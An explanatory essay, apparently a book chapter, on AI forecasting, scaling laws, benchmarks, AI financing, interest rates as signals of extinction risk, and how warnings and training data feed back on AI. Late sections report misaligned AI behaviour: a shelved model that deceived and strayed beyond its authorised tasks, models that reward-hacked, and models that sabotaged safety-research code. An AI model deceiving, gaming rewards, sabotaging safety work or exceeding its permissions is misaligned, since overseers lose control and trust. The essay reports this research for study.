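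According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, is a huge advance on GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, by the company's own measure of progress. But OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

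### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next token, usually a word or part of a word, in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Developers often quote perplexity instead, which is e^loss. A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of about 2, so its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

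In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls in a regular way as developers use more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations, to train a model:

loss = a × (compute)^(−c)

Here a is a constant, unrelated to the a in the forecasting model. Kaplan's team estimated c at about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.79. To halve the loss, a developer would need about a million times (2^20) the compute. Later versions of the law add a floor that no model can get below, because part of any text is unpredictable.

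The formula has the same shape as the experience curve for solar panels, with compute in place of cumulative output. Like the formula for neutrons in Fermi's pile, it has no term for belief, so ten times the compute would lower the loss by 11% even if every investor doubted it. But investors pay for the compute only if they expect a return. Their belief therefore has no effect on the exponent c (the response b is zero), but it does bring forward the date when a model of a given size exists (b is positive).

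Forecasters also have to guess what a model will be able to do, because the law predicts its loss and not its abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. One reason is that small errors accumulate. If a model has to get all 20 steps of a maths problem right, and gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves 12% of such problems. At 97% it solves 54%, and at 99% it solves 82%, so a smooth improvement in single steps looks like a sudden jump in the score.

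### Scoring the forecasts

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly optimistic. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, almost reaching the forecast for 2025. By 2025 the best models had come close to a perfect score, and MATH was no longer useful for comparing them.

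The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions. In 2025 it scored the forecasts that had come due. On four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. The same forecasters had expected too much progress on cheap green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about all technology.

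Other forecasts about AI were too high. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. The developers expected AI tools to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with the tools than without. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described very fast progress towards AI that automates its own development. When they checked their measurable predictions for 2025, they found that progress had been about 65% as fast as they had described.

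| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best score on exam questions in 57 subjects by June 2022 | 57% | 67.5% |
| Recognising deliberately altered pictures by June 2022 | 70% | 66% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Gold-medal score in July 2025 |
| Effect of AI tools on developers' working time, early 2025 | 24% less | 19% more |
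| Pace of progress in 2025, compared with *AI 2027* | 100% | About 65% |

The sample is small and badly chosen, and several rows depend on the same advances. Still, forecasters mostly underestimated scores on exams with clear right answers, and the largest overestimate was of how much AI would help with ordinary work. Developers can train a model on problems that a computer can mark, but they have no automatic way to mark most of an employee's work.

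The developers in METR's trial may only have been early in predicting that AI would speed up their work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that more recent models make developers considerably faster. Someone grading the prediction in 2025 would have marked it wrong, but might have to change that grade a year later, as with Kahn and Wiener's forecast of battery-powered cars.

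### A sudden fall in loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that AI companies normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's own computer code after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good answers.

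In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss across 13 models since GPT-3.5 fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The yearly fall in perplexity increased from about 2% to about 14%.

Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute would have made the loss fall more slowly each year. If the loss starts at 1 and compute grows tenfold each year, the loss drops by 0.11 in the first year, 0.10 in the second and 0.09 in the third. For the fall to speed up, OpenAI must have increased its compute much faster than before, found better ways to use it, or measured something wrongly.

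In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks the explanation is a backlog of improvements. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then, the company also had far more chips than its earlier models had used. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements that had piled up, and then trained several larger models in quick succession.

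The "seven times faster" comparison is between an unusually fast period and an unusually slow one. By a rough calculation, the loss fell by about 0.07 between GPT-3.5 and February 2026, then by about 0.12 over the next nine months. The average over the whole four years is about 0.05 a year, which is twice the early rate but only a third of the recent one. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

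The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI made the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that the test sample was small and that the figures may not account for a change in tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI measured loss per token without correcting for the change, its figures understate early progress and exaggerate the later acceleration. But a change made in 2024 would not explain the fall in 2026.

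AI may also be speeding up its own development. According to a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this implies individual researchers there were more than twice as productive. The backlog seems the better explanation for most of the break, because it accounts for the slow years as well as the fast months. Results in 2027 should help test this, because the loss should soon fall more slowly as the backlog runs out, while help from AI should increase as the models improve.

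Pretraining is only one source of gains in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and a later OpenAI model, o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which curves best predicted results they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

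OpenAI's figures help to settle an argument from late 2024, when many reports said that scaling had stopped working. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed most people and seemed to confirm those reports. The figures suggest that sceptics were right that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, but any who concluded that AI would stop improving were wrong, because reinforcement learning was already producing better models and pretraining later recovered. A good loss did not guarantee a good reception, since GPT-4.5's loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026.

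Even the acceleration in abilities may be less dramatic than it looks. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread started that year and added to since, separates the trend by company. The rate of improvement roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Each company sped up once, perhaps when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. A forecaster who saw only the leading model at each date could mistake these two separate speedups for continuous acceleration.

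### Benchmarks that wear out

A forecast of AI capability needs a measure, and popular benchmarks do not stay useful for long. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, each with tests that a correct solution should pass. OpenAI helped create it in 2024, and companies soon quoted their scores in almost every announcement of a new model. In February 2026, OpenAI said it no longer trusted the benchmark, partly because models had seen some of the problems and their solutions during training. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

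That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. A model that wrote a correct solution every time, but could not guess what the faulty tests required, would score only about 84%. The best models were then scoring about 81%, so a forecaster who saw their scores level off could have concluded that AI was reaching its limits, when the models had few fair problems left to solve. A model that remembered the original solutions could score higher than 84% without being any better at programming.

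AI-written code can also pass a benchmark's tests without being good enough to use. In March 2026, METR reported that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI agents' solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A developer who forecast the score correctly but treated it as a measure of usefulness would still have overestimated the models.

Publishing stock patterns weakened them. Publicity also affects AI benchmarks, but it raises scores, because the questions spread across the internet into the training data and companies work on whatever the benchmark tests. Scores therefore rise much more than the ability they are supposed to measure.

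People's belief in AI has also distorted experiments. METR wanted to repeat its trial with newer models, which meant asking developers to do some tasks without AI. Many had come to rely on it and left out tasks they did not want to do without it. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial would underestimate AI's benefit. METR now considers the method unreliable.

Pretraining loss is harder to spoil than a list of questions, as long as the developer keeps the test text secret. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and not to cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss figures in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves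 out reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and loss would then become a worse guide to what their models can do.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect from models that anyone can download. Among those with the same pretraining loss, ability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress.

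### Debt, share prices and two memos

Investors' confidence has been less steady than the models' progress. In one week of November 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Prices partly recovered, then fell again. On 4 December the Nasdaq fell 2.4% and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 7.8%. Oracle, which rents computing power to OpenAI, reached its lowest share price in more than three years that day.

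Xinhua linked Nvidia's fall that day to a report that the company would miss a deadline for filing its accounts. The day before, senators had questioned the company's chief executive about the suspected diversion of its chips. OpenAI's weak revenue, also in the news, bears on whether customers will pay for better models, and the share prices depend on that. None of this news was evidence about how a model's loss falls with compute.

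The companies increasingly pay for their data centres with borrowed money. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the year before. Their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion, and some of those commitments do not appear as debt in their accounts. For example, a separate company may borrow the money for a data centre that the cloud company promises to rent for many years. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls such financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one place is becoming more likely to spread. It adds that demand for money to build AI may be pushing up interest rates around the world.

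In a "circular" deal, an AI company funds its own customer. Marks gives the example of Nvidia's plan, announced in 2025, to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys or leases Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI's customers spend less than it expects, Nvidia can lose both sales and the value of its investment, two losses that look separate but can happen together, as with the pooled mortgages.

Debt is also a poor way to fund this kind of bet, as a colleague of Marks points out. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into each of ten AI companies, and nine fail and leave nothing. If the tenth company's shares rise twentyfold, a shareholder gets back $200 million on the $100 million invested. A lender who lent the same amounts at 10% interest for a year gets back $11 million. Shareholders can do well even if most of the companies fail, but lenders need nearly all of them to survive. Lenders can also lose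 money if the technology succeeds a few years late. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, listed late profits among the risks in November, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

Marks wrote about AI in December 2025 and again less than three months later, and comparing the two memos helps show which claims the evidence had changed. In December, he declined to judge whether AI companies were building too much. He noted that most of their spending had so far come out of profits, but they were beginning to need debt. Oracle, Meta and Alphabet had sold 30-year bonds, with Meta and Alphabet paying at most one percentage point more than the US government. Marks asked whether lenders should accept thirty years of technological uncertainty for so little extra interest.

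He also repeated Templeton's claim that things really are different 20% of the time, and added that acting on the belief that things are different "is what causes it to not be different". This is persuasive about profits, as with the British railways, but it doesn't apply to what the models can do, since a glut of data centres would not make them worse at programming.

By February, when he wrote *AI Hurtles Ahead* (Marks, 2026), Marks had become much more confident about the technology. New models could carry out long tasks on their own, and companies were buying more chips to serve existing customers, whereas earlier they had bought them mainly to train models in the hope of finding customers. He thought people were more likely to underestimate AI's potential than to exaggerate it. But he still expected companies to waste a lot of money on data centres, and said it would take ten years to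 find out whether the profits justified the spending. He repeated his December advice to take a moderate position and avoid betting everything either way.

Marks had learned about the new models partly from a 10,000-word tutorial he asked Claude to write. He said it made a good case for the technology and its growing sales but did not cover whether AI companies were reasonably priced. His firm's interests may also have influenced his view, since it owns stakes in some data centres and its parent company was raising $10 billion for AI infrastructure. Even so, his separation of the two questions has held up well. In February, when demand exceeded supply, he warned that growth in demand might slow. By November, OpenAI's revenue had not grown for at least two months, though its models kept improving.

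### Would a crash delay the technology?

If investors lose money on AI shares and bonds, they will pay for less compute, which the scaling law implies will slow progress. Epoch AI's data on chip sales show that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the compute used to train the largest models grows at that rate, it will be 39 times larger after four years (2.5^4). If investors withdraw and growth drops to 1.5-fold a year, it will be only 5 times larger after four years (1.5^4) and will take nine years to reach 39 times. With c = 0.05, the models' loss after four years would be 83% of today's level at the faster rate and 92% at the slower one. If growth slowed this way, a technically sound forecast that assumed the boom would continue would predict progress too early.

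This calculation leaves out improvements in how efficiently developers use compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed to reach the same ability by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

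Effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency, or the amount of compute the old methods would have needed to get the same result. If compute grows 2.5-fold and efficiency 1.9-fold each year, effective compute rises about 500-fold in four years. The table shows how long the same rise takes under other assumptions.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Years to a 500-fold rise |
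|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 4 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 6 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 7.7 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 4.7 |
| None | 1.9-fold | 9.7 |

So if researchers keep finding improvements at the old rate, the crash causes a delay of two years instead of five. Their progress might slow, though, because they need compute to test their ideas and money to produce better data. Some improvements also work only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes a small model 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a model trained with 100,000 times as much compute 4 times as efficient. A crash that held back large models would also delay such gains, which makes the third row of the table more plausible. But if AI is taking over part of the research, efficiency could grow faster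 than before, and the delay would be less than a year.

A crash would also leave the existing chips in place. When sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year accounts for about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. If sales then fell by half and stayed there, the total would still more than double in four years, before subtracting chips that wore out. Marks expects that buyers might get bankrupt data centres for a small fraction of what they cost, much as later internet companies bought fibre cheaply. Chips become outdated much sooner than fibre, so the leftover chips would help for a few years at most.

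The richest companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, could keep building with the large profits from their other businesses, whereas start-ups depend on investors. But profits would not pay for everything. In late 2025 the five biggest spenders had about $350 billion in the bank between them, Marks reports, while analysts expected close to $500 billion of spending on AI in the following year. Shareholders who had just lost a lot of money might also press these companies to spend less.

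Governments might step in with funding for military reasons, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, which no private investor would have paid for. They could afford a few very large models, but probably not the whole industry's spending. The Bank of England says government debt is rising worldwide, which leaves less money for responding to the next shock.

All of this assumes that the crash starts in finance, for example because lenders refuse to renew loans to data centres. Investors might instead withdraw because the models had stopped improving or customers had little use for them. The original forecast would then have been wrong for reasons that more money could not have fixed. Loss figures could help to distinguish these cases. If loss is still falling with compute as the scaling law predicts when the money runs out, the delay is mostly financial, and a forecast for 2030 might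 still come true in 2032 or 2033.

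## Warnings of AI catastrophe

Some people who expect AI to keep improving warn that systems more capable than people could pursue goals nobody intended, and could kill everyone or take control permanently. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers about the effects of human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. If such warnings are exaggerated, one might hope that traders would correct them, as they sometimes correct share prices.

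### A contract that nobody can collect

A market contract that paid $1 million if humanity were extinct by 2040 would be worth nothing to its owner, who would be dead if it ever paid out. A seller would keep the sale price if humanity survived and would never have to pay if it didn't. Sellers would therefore undercut one another until the price was about zero, whether the true risk was 0.01% or 50%.

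Reversing the contract so that it pays $1 in 2040 if humanity survives doesn't help. It is worth the same as an ordinary safe bond that pays $1 in 2040, because the bond is also worthless after extinction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows more generally that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on what investors expect if money still matters by then.

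But the two prices should fall together when investors see more danger, because both assets are promises that may become worthless. A lower bond price means a higher interest rate. Interest rates might therefore reflect how much danger investors see, even though no contract on extinction can.

### What interest rates can reveal

Chow and colleagues turned this idea into a way of forecasting AI. It uses the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. In a simple version of the standard theory,

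r = impatience + annual extinction risk + γ × growth

Impatience is the extra interest people want just for waiting. The number γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. When γ is 1, someone who will be 10% richer next year values a dollar then about 10% less than a dollar now, so they want an interest rate about 10 percentage points higher to lend for the year. A lender who thinks there is a 5% chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy the repayment wants a rate about 5 percentage points higher.

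With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, γ at 1 and no extinction risk, the interest rate r is 3%. If people expect growth of 10%, r rises to 11%. If they expect growth to stay at 2% but also expect an extinction risk of 5% a year, r is 8%. So investors would save less and push rates up whether they expected AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

An interest rate of 8% could equally come from expected growth of 7% and no danger. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, prove that no asset price can distinguish between the most extreme outcomes, which they call "doom" and "bliss", because money is useless after either. High rates could not confirm a warning of catastrophe, but low rates would count against both extremes. Share prices are even less informative, because extinction would wipe out profits, while rapid growth would raise both profits and the interest rate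 at which investors discount them.

Chow and colleagues compared the yields on inflation-linked government bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. British data, the longest series, begin in 1985, so they cover only three full, non-overlapping decades. The researchers therefore also used 30 years of inflation forecasts from 89 countries and found similar results. Several earlier studies had found a weak link or none, but many of those used short-term rates. Over a year or two, high rates slow the economy, which hides the long-run relationship.

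All of this evidence comes from economies growing at ordinary rates. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as causing growth above 30% a year or human extinction, and nobody has observed how bond markets behave ahead of either one. Their evidence on the effect of extinction risk comes from studies of how people save when they face a higher risk of dying. Those people could still leave money to their children, which extinction would prevent.

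In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

### How much risk would show?

Low rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of a transformation, but poor evidence about smaller risks. Suppose the real rate would be 3% without any danger, and investors come to believe in a constant yearly risk of extinction. The formula gives these rates on a 30-year bond:

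| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Yearly risk | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 0.35% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 0.95% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 7.4% | 10.4% |

A 10% chance that everyone will die within 30 years would alarm most people, but it raises the 30-year real interest rate by only about a third of a percentage point. Other forces move rates much more. The 30-year real rate was below zero for part of 2021, and no sensible inputs to this formula give a negative rate.

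Real rates have risen a lot since then. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%, which he called the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. The 30-year rate reached 3.02% on 20 August, according to Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports a 10-year real rate of 2.91% on 2 December. Halperin thinks such rates rule out any strong expectation of 30% growth in the near future, but says an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

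AI companies' borrowing may also be pushing up interest rates. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade to bond sales by AI companies and governments. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term American yields to AI, mostly because of expected growth.

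Others doubt that AI has much to do with it. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argues that government deficits are to blame, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, made a more systematic test, using four estimates of the real rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. That rate had risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but the changes in the estimates during the three days around each piece of major AI news added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise at most, and they call the rest a puzzle.

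Even if AI accounted for a fifth of a one-point rise, and that whole share reflected fear of extinction, those 0.2 points would imply a roughly 6% chance of extinction over 30 years. The rise is far too poorly understood to support such a precise estimate.

### Bond yields and new models

Andrews and Farboodi studied long-term government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which the forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved earlier. If investors had reacted to faster AI progress by expecting rapid growth or catastrophe, yields should have risen.

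In the simple theory, the average release lowered the expected yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 percentage points, or expected growth by 0.049 points if γ is 2. These figures become implausible when added up. Over 30 releases, the yearly chance would have fallen by about 2.9 points, so investors must have started with a chance of at least 2.9% a year, or nearly 60% over 30 years, which few can have believed in 2022. If only growth expectations changed, they must have dropped by about 1.5 points during a boom in AI investment.

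Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, widened the sample to 47 models, including 23 "open-weight" models that anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases but rose by a similar amount around the open ones, so the average effect was close to zero. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely. But open and closed models use much the same technology, so the split also makes it more likely that something other than beliefs about AI's power moved the yields, or that the pattern is partly chance.

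The theory itself may be at fault, because the growth in the formula is the growth that bond buyers expect in their own spending. A worker might expect automation to halve their income over ten years while the owners of AI companies grow rich. That worker's growth rate is about −7% a year, so the formula gives an interest rate of about −6%. Such a worker would accept a loss in return for a safe place to keep money. The economist Caleb Maresca has built a model along these lines. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his result that growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

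An earlier model by the same economist produced the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), richer households control more of the AI labour, so everybody tries to build up wealth before it arrives. Firms have to offer one-year interest rates of 10% to 16% to attract savings, compared with about 3% without this competition. If reasonable assumptions can put rates at either 0% or 16%, a rate near 3% is weak evidence about AI until someone establishes which assumptions are right.

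Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a related doubt, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth that gives people more of what they already own makes an extra dollar less valuable to them. But if AI made it possible to buy ten more years of healthy life, many people would want to save as much as they could.

### Who would make the trade?

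Interest rates reflect a danger only if people who see it trade on it. Someone who expects extinction in 15 years could borrow at today's rates and spend the money, expecting never to repay it. But lenders want collateral or a steady income, so most people cannot borrow much more than they already do. And a person who sees a 5% risk each year still has to repay the loan in the more likely case that nothing happens.

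A professional could bet against long-term bonds instead. At a real rate of 3%, a promise of $100 in 30 years costs $41. If fear pushed the rate to 8%, the price would fall to $10, and a trader who had sold the bond short would gain $31. The trader profits only if other investors become afraid while there is still time to spend the money. If the rate first dropped to 2%, the price would rise to $55 and the trader would lose a third of the amount bet. Clients might then withdraw their money, as Shleifer and Vishny argued about arbitrage in general. The American government bond market is worth around $30 trillion, so if believers had $100 billion between them, that would equal about 0.3% of the market.

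Traders who think the danger of extinction is imaginary can profit from being right more easily than traders who fear it. If exaggerated fear had pushed rates to 8%, the doubters could have lent at 8% and, if right, collected. Markets are therefore better at correcting too much fear of extinction than too little. But real rates are near 3%, which shows no sign of excessive fear for traders to correct.

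They would also be correcting only a price, which could affect the danger itself only indirectly. At 8%, a company that borrowed $10 billion for a data centre would pay $500 million a year more in interest than at 3%, and might build less.

### Warnings that lead to precaution

A warning of AI catastrophe can make the catastrophe less likely by leading people to take care, just as a forecast of a wheat glut can make the glut less likely. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% without a warning and the response b is −0.5, publishing a forecast of 20% lowers the chance to 10%.

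AI developers are unusually well placed to act on such warnings. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the development of AI by AI systems themselves. The letter did not slow anything down directly, but its signatories build the systems they are worried about, which puts them in a similar position to the engineer who could deflect Harel's asteroid.

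Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Without warnings about misaligned AI, OpenAI might not have run such tests. But it also had ordinary commercial reasons to hold the model back, because customers dislike deceptive software. After a short pause, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

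If no AI catastrophe happens, it will be hard to tell whether precaution prevented it. People disagreed about the same question after the millennium bug. Many old programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900, so companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people decided that the warnings had been a hoax, while engineers credited the repairs. Both sides had a point. Countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, but they may have benefited from software that others had fixed.

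Engineers could test for the millennium bug by setting a computer's clock forward and seeing whether its programs failed. Nobody can safely rehearse a full AI catastrophe, although developers can test for parts of one, such as deception. Waiting also provides little evidence. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe by 2040 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, which favours the second by a factor of only 1.1.

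### Warnings that attract rivals

A warning that AI could become powerful enough to threaten humanity also promotes AI. Someone who believes AI could become that powerful but doubts the danger has a reason to build it, and someone who believes both may want to build it before a less careful rival does.

Warnings about AI were part of the reason OpenAI was founded. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2023, Altman credited Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, with getting many people interested in building general AI, helping DeepMind, an AI company, get funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but his 2015 email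 shows the same reasoning before the company existed. In 1939, news of a possible nuclear chain reaction similarly drew Germany and Britain into nuclear research.

Competition adds danger in two ways, by increasing the number of dangerous systems and by leaving less time to test each one. Suppose a single developer with plenty of time has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A warning then attracts two rivals, and all three hurry, which raises the chance to 4% each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%. The same warning could instead lead all three to test so carefully that each has a 0.5% chance, for a combined chance of 1.5%, below the original 2%.

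So b could be positive or negative, depending on whether the listeners can trust one another to be careful. Warnings have clearly had both effects. They helped to start at least one of the leading companies and to create the safety tests that those companies now run. Without the warnings, somebody would probably still have built large language models, because they are commercially useful, but perhaps a few years later and with less testing. It is hard to say whether that would have been safer.

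### Do published probabilities change behaviour?

These feedbacks depend on people taking notice. Most of the evidence on whether published probabilities change behaviour comes from elections. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that betting markets can influence events by giving everyone the same number to react to, but accepts earlier findings that public forecasts have mixed effects, which depend on context and are often overstated. Donors, party officials and journalists respond much more than ordinary voters.

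After President Biden's poor debate in June 2024, the price of a contract on his withdrawal rose from about 19% to about 50% by the next day, and commentators cited it widely. Biden withdrew in July. But party officials had watched the debate too, and Nechepurenko does not claim that the market caused their panic. A contract on a Trump victory rose by 11 percentage points after the debate but lost most of the gain within four hours. Nechepurenko expects a price to influence people more if it lasts, if many traders agree on it and if other markets show the same figure.

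Experts' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are steady enough, but they range from under 1% to over 50%, so there is no common number to act on. However, a few hundred executives and officials make the decisions, and that kind of audience does respond to forecasts. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in response to test results for one model, not a published probability. These decision-makers probably give more weight to a direct measurement of a system than to an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

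### Text that becomes training data

Predictions about AI could affect how AI behaves, whereas predictions about Merton's comet don't affect its orbit. The text that language models learn from includes essays and stories in which AI turns against people. A model that has learned how AIs usually behave in such text might behave the same way when someone tells it that it is an AI.

In January 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea by training models on invented documents. One set described Claude as often exploiting flaws in how its tasks are scored, which researchers call reward hacking, and the other described it as never doing so. Neither set demonstrated the behaviour, but models trained on the first became more likely to cheat. Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the most serious behaviour.

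Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch and varied how much of the training text discussed well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), far fewer than commercial models have. Extra documents about misaligned AI made misaligned behaviour noticeably more common, while extra documents about aligned AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

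Another Anthropic team, led by Monte MacDiarmid, found in 2025 that the meaning a model attaches to an action can matter as much as the action. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also started to misbehave in unrelated ways. In one test, they tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Standard safety training made them behave well in ordinary conversations, but not when they carried out tasks on their own. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that the wider misbehaviour in the MacDiarmid study disappeared when training documents broke the link between this kind of cheating and being bad, even though the models still learned to cheat.

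Together, these experiments are good evidence that b is above zero for text about AI, but much weaker evidence that warnings have made today's leading models dangerous. The researchers added whole collections of documents, whereas one essay of 10,000 tokens would be about a billionth of a training set of 10 trillion. Companies also train their models much more heavily after pretraining than these researchers did. *Alignment midtraining for animals* attributes to the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger the worry that the effect could grow once models come to see themselves as superhuman, because writing about superhuman AI is especially negative.

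Developers could address this problem without anyone having to stop publishing warnings. Tice's team reduced misalignment by adding text about well-behaved AI to the training data, which a company can do without deleting any warnings. Developers could also exclude the warnings from training, and people could still read them.

### Can history count against the warnings?

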